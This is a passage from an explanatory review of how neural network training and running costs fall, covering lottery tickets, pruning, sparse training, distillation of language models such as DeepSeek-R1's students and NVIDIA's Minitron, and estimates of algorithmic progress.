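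Their explanation concerns the randomness in training, which shows a network its examples in a random order. They made two copies of a network, trained each with a different order, and then tested the networks on the straight line between the two results:

instability = highest error of αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α from 0 to 1, minus the average error of W₁ and W₂

Near-zero instability means both copies ended up in the same valley of the loss. LeNet was stable from the start. For the larger networks, error at points between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing unless the copies split after some training. At the sparsest levels studied, pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable. A possible explanation is that a mask suits one particular valley, and until the network becomes stable, a different order of examples can send it into another.

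Rewinding still requires training the full network to completion to find the mask, but it shows how much compute a better method could save. Suppose a developer knew the right mask for ResNet-50 after 5.5% of training, and the mask kept a third of the weights. On ideal hardware, the whole run would take 0.055 + 0.945 × 0.33, or about 37%, of the usual arithmetic.

### Training a pruned shape from fresh weights

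When pruning removes whole neurons or filters, the starting values may not matter. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, took the shapes that pruning methods produced and trained them from fresh random weights. They did this once with the same number of passes over the data as the original network, and once with more passes, to use up to the same compute. These are some of their ImageNet accuracies:

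| Pruned network | Original | Pruned and retrained | Fresh weights, same passes | Fresh weights, more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, some filters removed | 73.3% | 72.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| VGG-11, half the channels removed | 70.8% | 68.6% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50, 60% of individual weights removed | 76.2% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 74.9% |

In the first two rows, training the small network directly worked better than pruning a large one. An engineer who has chosen the shape in advance, for example by halving the width of every layer, therefore doesn't need to train the large network. This reduces the total amount of training only modestly, because the small network did best with extra training passes.

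If the pruning method chooses the shape, someone has to train a large network to find it, but only once, because the shape can be reused. Liu and colleagues gave a VGG-19 the layer proportions of a pruned VGG-16 that had been trained on different images, and it was much more efficient than a uniformly thinned network. This worked because VGG networks have far more spare capacity in some layers than in others. In newer designs such as ResNets, pruning thinned the stages almost evenly, and the shapes it found were often no better than uniform ones.

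The third row, where pruning removed individual weights, favors inheriting trained weights. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) also reports that newer pruning methods, including its own, beat retraining from fresh weights.

Liu and colleagues also tested lottery tickets and traced most of their disagreement with Frankle and Carbin to the learning rate. With 80% of VGG-16's weights removed and a low learning rate, the original starting weights gave 92.8% accuracy and fresh ones gave 92.1%. At the higher rate that most people use, both gave 93.7%. Frankle and Carbin accept that fresh weights are enough at this sparsity. In VGG-19, a similar network, they found tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights, but they had to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Fresh weights did much worse at such sizes.

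### Pruning before training

Picking the right weights at the start would avoid the search, and several methods try to do this by scoring the untrained weights. SNIP, for example, runs some training data through the network and scores each weight by |g × w|, where w is the weight and g is the slope of the loss with respect to it. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared SNIP, two other published methods and plain magnitude pruning. It measured the highest sparsity at which each method's pruned network still matched the full network's accuracy.

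| Network | Random pruning before training | Best method before training | Magnitude pruning after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 89.3% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Low | No better than random | 73.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Low | No better than random | 67.2% |

They then shuffled the masks, keeping the number of deleted weights in each layer but choosing at random which ones to delete. The networks did just as well or better, so the only useful information in the scores was how many weights to delete from each layer. By contrast, shuffling a mask made after training lowers accuracy, so that mask does contain information about individual weights.

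The same scoring methods worked better when applied after some training. But the pruned network didn't match the full network's accuracy unless pruning happened nearly halfway through training, and sometimes not even then. In these experiments, the pruned network then repeated the whole training schedule. If a network loses 70% of its weights at the halfway point and then restarts the schedule, training takes 80% of the original arithmetic even on ideal hardware (50% before pruning and 30% after).

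*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) concludes that lottery tickets probably exist quite generally but have never become a practical training method. It quotes Jonathan Frankle saying in 2023 that people should no longer work on them as a research area.

### Pretraining sparse language models

Pruned language models have more trouble outperforming smaller dense models than pruned image classifiers do, because smaller dense language models work well. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) therefore argues that a model with half its weights removed should be compared with a dense model half the size, trained with the same total compute.

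They deleted weights gradually between 25% and 75% of the way through training, and fitted this law to the final loss:

L = (a_S(1 − S)^b_S + c_S) × (1/N)^b_N + (a_D/D)^b_D + c

Here S is sparsity, N is the number of weights that remain, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. For the same N, a sparser model has a lower loss, though the gains diminish quickly. But it starts out larger, so it takes more compute to train. By the paper's formula, compared with a dense model with the same N and D, a 50% sparse model takes 1.4 times the compute, a 75% sparse one 2.1 times, and an 87.5% sparse one 3.6 times. That extra compute could instead go to training the dense model for longer. Sparsity is more worthwhile in long training runs, where additional data helps a dense model less.

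Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found a simpler rule after comparing 80 pruning schedules. They started from the standard law for dense models,

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

and replaced N with the average number of weights over the whole of training. The revised law predicted the loss of sparse and dense models equally well.

Under this rule, the sparse model saves no training compute, because the same average also determines the compute. Suppose a model starts with 400 million weights, ends with 100 million and averages 250 million. It should reach the same loss as a dense model that has 250 million weights throughout and sees the same text. Training either model takes 6 × 250 million × D operations, where D is the number of training tokens. The sparse model saves compute only at inference, where it needs 40% as much arithmetic per token. Training compute is equal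 only if deleted weights take no computation, but the researchers' software still multiplied by the zeros. Their main models had 58 to 468 million parameters, and a check with models above a billion gave the same result.

### When text is scarce

The main evidence for a real training saving comes from models trained repeatedly on the same text. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained 500 language models on up to 2.6 billion different tokens, repeated up to 16 times. They used dynamic sparse training, which keeps the number of active weights constant but regularly deletes the smallest and activates others at random.

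Rereading text is less useful than reading new text. Wu and colleagues express the value of U tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, as an equivalent amount of new text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Sixteen passes over the same text (R = 15) are therefore equivalent to one pass over about 5.3 times as much new text for a dense model, and about 7.1 times as much for a model at 50% sparsity.

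By one calculation, a sparse model could match the best possible dense model with an eighth to a tenth of the training compute. Trained on 1.3 billion different tokens, it would need 0.68 billion active weights instead of the dense model's 2.6 billion.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller saving in practice:

- The figure appears to count only operations on active weights. At the roughly 60% sparsity used for 1.3 billion tokens, a chip that processed the zeros too would do 2.5 times as much arithmetic, which would cut an eightfold saving to about threefold.
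- The target is the lowest loss a dense model can reach on that text with unlimited compute. Dense training makes very slow progress near that limit, so the saving would probably be smaller for a slightly easier target.
- For 130 billion tokens, the comparison involves a dense model with 320 billion parameters. The largest they used to check the law was equivalent to 7.7 billion.

Even without repetition, loss fell slightly as sparsity rose with the number of active weights held fixed. Jin and colleagues' rule would predict no change. The difference may come from letting the set of active weights change during training, so the final set is selected from more connections.

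Dynamic sparse training has also been unstable for language models. Adam, the usual training algorithm, sets the size of each weight's step from a running record of its past gradients (the slopes that training follows). *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a newly activated weight has no such record, so its first step is about 3.2 times the intended learning rate. Many such steps at once make the loss jump. The paper's fix restarts Adam's step counter for each new weight and raises its learning rate gradually. It also saves memory by storing gradients and Adam's records only for active weights.

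The 2:4 pattern offers a smaller gain, but current NVIDIA chips can deliver it. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) describes training Llama models with 1 and 7 billion parameters this way. Accuracy fell slightly, but mixing in ordinary dense steps recovered it. The best mix was one dense step per sparse step for the smaller model and 3.5 dense steps per sparse step for the larger. If a sparse step took half as long as a dense one, training time would fall by 25% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger.

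### Why reinforcement learning needs so few weights

Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model, can change far fewer weights than pretraining does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed by more than a tiny rounding tolerance. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, changed 85% or more.

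Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better, and their weights were almost the same. As with lottery tickets, finding the subnetwork required a full training run first. The researchers think the changes are sparse mainly because the model learns from text close to what it would already write, which requires only small adjustments.

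In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) found that the search is unnecessary in this setting. They picked 1% of the weights at random in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained only those, with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. Nearly all of 20 random subsets matched or beat full training on mathematics and sorting tasks, although any two subsets had almost no weights in common. Performance held up fairly well down to about 0.05% of the weights and collapsed at around 0.01%.

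The proposed explanation is that each reinforcement learning update can change the model's behavior in only a small number of independent ways (about 44 by one measurement), so almost any large enough random subset of the weights can produce the needed change. However, training collapsed more often when it updated only a random subset than when it updated all the weights.

These results concern adapting a pretrained model and provide little evidence about creating one. The compute for pretraining has already been used, and a sparse update doesn't make the model sparse, because the unchanged weights still process every token and contain most of the model's knowledge. Even in fine-tuning, the saving is mostly in memory, since Adewuyi and colleagues still computed gradients for every weight before discarding 99% of them. Skipping the discarded gradients would save at most about a third of the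 compute in each training step, because the forward pass and the error signal passed back between layers still use the whole network. It would not reduce the compute needed to generate the answers to be rewarded.

### Why large networks train well and then shrink

There are several explanations, and they give different reasons to hope for a cheap training method.

Frankle and Carbin conjecture that training mostly finds and improves a subnetwork that happened to start with good weights. A larger network contains more possible subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain a good one. If that is right, the good subnetwork exists before training, and a good enough test could find it then and save most of the compute, which would be a large and possibly sudden gain. But the tests tried so far identify only how much to thin each layer, and in larger networks the original starting weights weren't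 enough to train the subnetwork to full accuracy.

The rewinding results suggest that a large network may be needed mainly for the first few percent of training, until the valley it will end up in is determined. If the right mask were known by then, a developer could start with the dense network and shrink it early, saving perhaps two thirds of the arithmetic in the ResNet-50 example. Suitable masks exist at that stage, but nobody has found them without finishing the training first.

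Liu and colleagues argue that the large network is often just badly proportioned, and that pruning finds a better shape. If they are right, engineers could copy the improved shape and train it directly. This would be a one-time gain for each design. For language models the gain would be small if, as Frantar and colleagues write, changing only a transformer's width and depth already gives strong models at every size.

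Jin and colleagues' rule is the least encouraging for reducing training compute. If learning depends on the average number of weights in use, capacity that looks unnecessary at the end of training helped the network learn earlier, and removing it sooner would raise the loss. But the rule describes the outcome of gradual magnitude pruning, so a better way of choosing weights may still exist. Wu and colleagues' results may be an exception, and would matter more if developers ran short of new text.

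## How much of a large model's ability can a smaller one learn from it?

A small model can learn most of a much larger one's ability on the kinds of task its training examples cover. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for its 671-billion-parameter teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Much smaller students fall far behind on hard problems, and students probably learn less of the teacher's factual knowledge. Although someone still has to pay to train the large model, distillation avoids the difficulty of finding a good small network before training, because the small model learns from the trained large model's outputs.

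### Learning from probabilities

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version with a temperature, T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer i. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one moves them closer together. A higher temperature helps because a good classifier is often almost certain of the right answer, so the probabilities that show how it ranks the wrong answers are too small to affect training much. In the paper's example, a classifier is unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, and much less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

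The student trains on a weighted average of two losses:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + w × (−log q_correct)

The first part compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q, both at temperature T. The second part is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, at temperature 1, and usually works best with a small weight w. Raising the temperature shrinks the first part's gradients by a factor of about T², so multiplying that part by T² keeps the two in balance.

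Suppose the teacher's logits for the BMW photograph are 8, 4 and 0, and the student's are 4, 0 and 0. The last two rows show how strongly each part of the loss, before weighting, pushes the student's logits up or down.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's probabilities, T = 4 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
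| Push from the correct answer | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Push from the teacher, T × (pᵢ − qᵢ) | +0.36 | +0.13 | −0.49 |

The student's loss in this example is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = 0.886, where pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and qᵢ are the student's. Its minimum is 0.832, when the student matches the teacher exactly. Training on the correct answer alone lowers the student's probabilities for "truck" and "carrot" equally, while training on the teacher's probabilities raises "truck" and lowers "carrot", so the student learns that a BMW is more like a truck than a carrot.

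Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the large network had several protections against overfitting and the smaller one, when trained alone, had none. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After a correction to one number, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had learned about them only from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

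A language model does the same kind of classification at every token, with the whole vocabulary as the possible answers. Researchers who distill language models often leave the temperature at 1.

### Probabilities, text or grades

A language model can learn from a teacher in three main ways:

- **Full probabilities.** Both models read the same text, and the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token.
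- **Generated text.** The teacher writes answers, and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This works even when the developer can only buy the teacher's answers, as with Alpaca.
- **On-policy distillation.** The student writes the answers, and the teacher grades every token.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a student trained on the teacher's text sees only situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from unfamiliar text, and its errors compound.

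On-policy distillation trains the student on its own mistakes. In the simplest version, each token y that the student writes earns a reward of

log p_teacher(y) − log p_student(y)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't identify the step that was wrong. In one example, the student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan using only arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning got the heaviest penalties. The final answer got no penalty because it was predictable from that reasoning.

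The Qwen3 Technical Report compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's text. The model started at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to about 70%. It estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than training on more of a teacher's text would have, but it did not run that longer training. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher.

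### When distillation beats ordinary training

Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters for *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They fitted this formula to the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

- L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher.
- L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens.
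- N_S is the student's parameter count and D_S the number of tokens it trains on.
- The other letters are positive fitted constants.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factors before it measure how hard the teacher is to imitate. The teacher's size and training affect the student's predicted loss only through the teacher's own loss. The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1%, but as printed it never predicts that a student will beat its teacher, and some students did.

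Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on which compute the developer has to pay for. Using the approximations of 2 operations per parameter for reading a token and 6 for training on it,

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T is the teacher's parameter count and D_T is its number of training tokens. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's reading of the student's text, and the teacher's own training. Take a student with 1 billion parameters that trains on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion that trained on 140 billion.

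| What the developer pays for | Compute | Tokens of ordinary training for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Student only, with the teacher's outputs already stored | 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 100 billion |
| Student, plus running an existing teacher | 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP | 333 billion |
| Student, plus training and running the teacher | 7.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 trillion |

If a teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to some amount of compute, which is larger for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does as well. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that ordinary training always does better if the developer has to train a teacher just to make one student. Training a teacher can be worthwhile if it will have several students, or if people will use it as a product anyway.

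*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) suggests that the advantage of distillation over ordinary training can be small. Lu and Liu trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The best teachers lowered its perplexity on held-out text by 4.3%, from 12.2 to about 11.7. Ordinary training on 80 billion tokens reached 11.5. Running one of the best teachers, which had 3.8 billion parameters, took as much compute as training the student on another 37 billion tokens. The developer could therefore have reached at least as low a perplexity by using that compute for ordinary training, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher. A teacher the same size as the student takes less compute to run and gave the largest gain on accuracy benchmarks, so distillation may still have been the better use of compute for improving accuracy.

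### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

In the formula for the student's loss, a better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises the second, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Past some point, the second effect outweighs the first and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that this gap depends on how well the teacher and student can learn, so a small teacher that trained for a very long time can also be too strong for its student.

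Lu and Liu saw the same reversal. When all the teachers had trained on 300 billion tokens, the student's average benchmark accuracy rose by 4.3% with a teacher of its own size, 3.5% with one of 3.8 billion parameters and 2.8% with one of 8 billion. Their results only partly support the claim that a teacher's loss alone determines how much it helps the student. Three teachers of different sizes had almost the same perplexity, between 10.0 and 10.3, and they improved the student's perplexity on the same kind of text by 3.0% to 3.3%, but on other kinds of text the gains ranged from 5.4% to 7.6%.

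On-policy distillation has a similar limit. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to teach mathematics to Qwen2.5 models in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. A student with half a billion parameters reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. Across the student sizes tested, increasing the teacher's size helped only until it roughly matched the student's.

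### Pruning followed by distillation

A student doesn't have to start from random weights. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, made NVIDIA's Minitron models by cutting down a trained model and using the original as the teacher:

1. Run 1,024 text samples through the large model and score each neuron, attention head and layer by its effect on the output.
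2. List the model shapes that fit the target size, and cut the large model down to each of them.
3. Train each candidate briefly, on about 1.8 billion tokens, and keep the best.
4. Train that one to match the full model's probabilities.

"Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation" describes cutting Nemotron-4 from 15 billion parameters to 8 billion and then to 4 billion. Each smaller model was trained on 94 billion tokens, just over 1% of the 8 trillion used to train the original.

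| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B, the original | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 35.4 |
| Minitron 8B | 94 billion after pruning | 63.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Nemotron-3 8B, no teacher | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, no teacher | Over 15 trillion | 65.3 | 50.3 | 28.1 |
| Minitron 4B | 94 billion after pruning | 58.6 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
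| Qwen2 1.5B | 7 trillion | 56.5 | 58.5 | 31.1 |

Minitron 8B performs about as well as Llama-3 8B and far better than NVIDIA's earlier model of the same size, though that earlier model also had older training data. Minitron 4B does less well. The much smaller Qwen2 1.5B easily beats it on mathematics and code, so pruning a good large model doesn't guarantee the best small one.

Muralidharan and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison of ways to make a 4-billion-parameter model:

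| Method | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random weights, ordinary training | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Pruned from 15B, ordinary training | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15B, distilled | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B, distilled | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

The paper describes every row of the table except the 400-billion-token one as using equal compute. By its own count of operations per step, though, running the 15-billion-parameter teacher more than doubles the compute for each token, so 100 billion tokens of distillation should use as much compute as about 220 billion tokens of ordinary training. This doesn't change the conclusion, because even 400 billion tokens of training from random weights left MMLU scores near chance. Still, the distillation took less than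 1% of the compute used to train the 15-billion-parameter model.

The compute saving is modest if the whole family has to be trained. Making all three sizes this way takes 1.8 times less compute than training each from scratch. The saving could not exceed about 1.84 times even if the two smaller models required no compute, because the largest accounts for more than half of the compute needed to train all three from scratch.

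*Small LLMs* (2026) shows how much the comparison between pruning and training from scratch depends on whether the parent model's training compute is counted. A 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens averaged 55.5% on a set of benchmarks. A model of the same size, pruned from an 8-billion-parameter parent and retrained on 30 billion tokens, averaged 69.4%. But the parent had already been trained on 200 billion tokens. The combined compute for training the parent and retraining the pruned model would have been enough to train the small model from scratch on roughly 430 billion tokens.

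Later projects have often used more tokens to repair the pruned model.

| Project | What changed | Distillation tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 8B to 4B | 94 billion, plus 100 billion to adapt the teacher | *UniComp* |
| Nemotron-H 47B | 56B to 47B | 63 billion | *Nemotron-H* |
| Nemotron-H 4B | 8B to 4B | 380 billion | *Minitron-SSM* |
| Nemotron Nano 2, base model | Fewer layers, then narrower ones | About 480 billion | *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* |

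The figures come from *UniComp* (2026), *Nemotron-H* (2025), *Minitron-SSM* (2025) and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). Even 380 billion tokens is far fewer than the 3 to 18 trillion used to train most models of similar size. Mistral now makes a whole product line this way. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the company repeatedly prunes and distills its Mistral Small 3.1 model into smaller ones, which takes much less compute than training each from scratch.

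*Nemotron Elastic* (2025), which describes a way to fit several model sizes into one network, reports that compressed reasoning models kept their ability to reason only if their training included very long texts of about 49,000 tokens.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The company also released six student models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these were existing Qwen and Llama models trained on 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The students learned from the examples as ordinary text, with no reinforcement learning of their own. All scores below are percentages. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four answer options each.

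| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

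How much of its teacher's ability a student keeps depends on how hard the test is. The smallest student, with less than 1% of the teacher's parameters, kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter of its score on LiveCodeBench. Judging by MATH-500 alone would therefore overstate how many of the teacher's parameters are removable.

The last row shows a model without a teacher, for comparison. DeepSeek trained this 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It scored well below the student of the same size on every benchmark except MATH-500, where it trailed by less than three points.

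Much less text can be enough. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 920 of R1's answers scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.6% for the best of three models of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning. Some of the 920 problems came from earlier AIME competitions, which may have raised its score. Before this training, the model scored 16.8% on a single try, but with eight tries per problem, it solved 46.9% of them at least once. So the examples partly taught it to reliably use an ability it already had.

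Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning isn't always large. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites average scores of 71.6 for DeepSeek's distilled model and 58.5 for the one trained without a teacher, a gap of 13.1 points. The averages for a similar pair from Mistral are 60.7 and 58.9, a gap of 1.8 points. Some of DeepSeek's gap may therefore come from how it applied reinforcement learning to small models.

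Students have since improved as their teachers and starting models have improved. A later 8-billion-parameter student, which started from Qwen3 and learned from an updated R1, scored 86% on AIME 2024, higher than the original R1.

By 2026, developers often used distillation without making models smaller. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and several other leading models train separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then use on-policy distillation to combine their skills in one model. The teachers are usually the same size as the student. A mention of distillation in a technical report is therefore not evidence that the developer compressed a model.

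### What transfers poorly

Factual knowledge is the hardest thing for a small student model to learn from its teacher. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. Limited storage may be part of the reason. If a model can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li estimated, a 7-billion-parameter student can hold about 14 billion bits, however much its teacher stores.

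On-policy distillation also has difficulty teaching new facts. The teacher scores only text the student generates, and a student that was never trained on a name or date will almost never generate it, so the teacher has nothing to reward. Thinking Machines therefore had to train a model on the company's internal documents first, and used distillation only to restore the model's general behavior.

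How much breadth students lose is less clear, because developers mostly test them on the skills they were taught. DeepSeek's comparison of its students covers only mathematics, science and programming. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the results, the training sets typically consist of mathematics and coding problems with checked solutions. Good scores on such problems are weak evidence of ability in other areas, such as answering legal questions or holding long conversations.

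Even a skill developers care about may not come back after heavy pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a version of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B with half its layers removed. After about 94 billion tokens of distillation, the pruned model reached only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics and 34% on short Python problems.

Small students are also less reliable from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the AIME problems on an average attempt, but 83.3% when its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem was counted. This recovers most of the lost accuracy but takes 64 times the inference compute. Scores from single runs can also be misleading. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60% to 80% across repeated runs of the 32-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024. The test has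 only 30 problems, so larger models' scores vary as well. Evidence on longer tasks is thin, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether on-policy distillation will work for them.

### Was the teacher's size wasted?

When a student model learns an ability well from its teacher, it shows that a network of the student's size can hold that ability. Running the ability therefore doesn't require a model as large as the teacher, which saves storage and computation at inference. The teacher's training may still have been necessary, because the student learned from what that training produced.

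DeepSeek's experience suggests that a model may need to be larger to discover a skill than to copy it. Early in the project, the company tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Larger models did improve, but a 7-billion-parameter student later reached 55.5% on AIME by training on R1's answers. Small models can also improve without a teacher. Another 7-billion-parameter model, already specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% through reinforcement learning alone, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-following version.

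There is less reason to think a teacher is necessary for plain text prediction. Busbridge and colleagues found that a small model trained in the ordinary way always catches up with one taught by a larger model if it gets enough text and compute. But developers who already have a teacher can train each additional small model with much less compute. This is one reason a fixed level of ability takes less compute to reach over time, and it also leaves lawmakers to decide whether a student's training compute should include its teacher's.

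The teacher doesn't always have to be larger than the student. In every case where Bao and colleagues used a small specialist to teach a larger model, the student became better than its teacher. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with a half-billion-parameter teacher and 87.3% with a teacher of its own size. The specialist's training mattered more to the student than the specialist's size, and the student supplied much of the ability itself.

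Students can't easily get ahead of the best models. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond present abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This fits Branwen's account, in which the expensive network comes before the cheap one. With R1 the delay was very short because DeepSeek released the students together with their teacher.

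## How fast does a fixed level of ability get cheaper, and why?

The training compute needed for a given ability has probably fallen by a factor of two or three a year, though some estimates are much higher. The price of running a model with that ability has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, or about three after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The two rates have different causes, though writers often treat them as one, partly because both are near three. Better data and a few changes in method that help more at larger scale explain most of the measured gain in training efficiency. Running costs have fallen because small models keep improving, probably in large part through distillation.

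### Training compute for a given loss

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate for the research group Epoch AI. They collected over 200 results of language models on two standard text collections from 2012 to 2023, and fitted scaling laws with an added term for progress over time. In simplified form, such a law assumes that a model's loss depends on its effective compute:

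effective compute = training compute × gᵗ

Here t is time in years, and g is the yearly factor by which better methods increase what each operation achieves. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The study assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, but some developers have better methods than others at any given time. Anson Ho, its first author, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The estimates Ho gathered there range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error bars. Ho's own best guess, which also counts the later stages of training, was about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

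### Methods that help more at scale

An eight-month halving time adds up to an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. To find the inventions responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed one component of a small language model at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76, still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

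Their explanation is that some methods save more as compute grows. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a × C^(−α) with an old method and as b × C^(−β) with a new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new method needs less compute by a factor of

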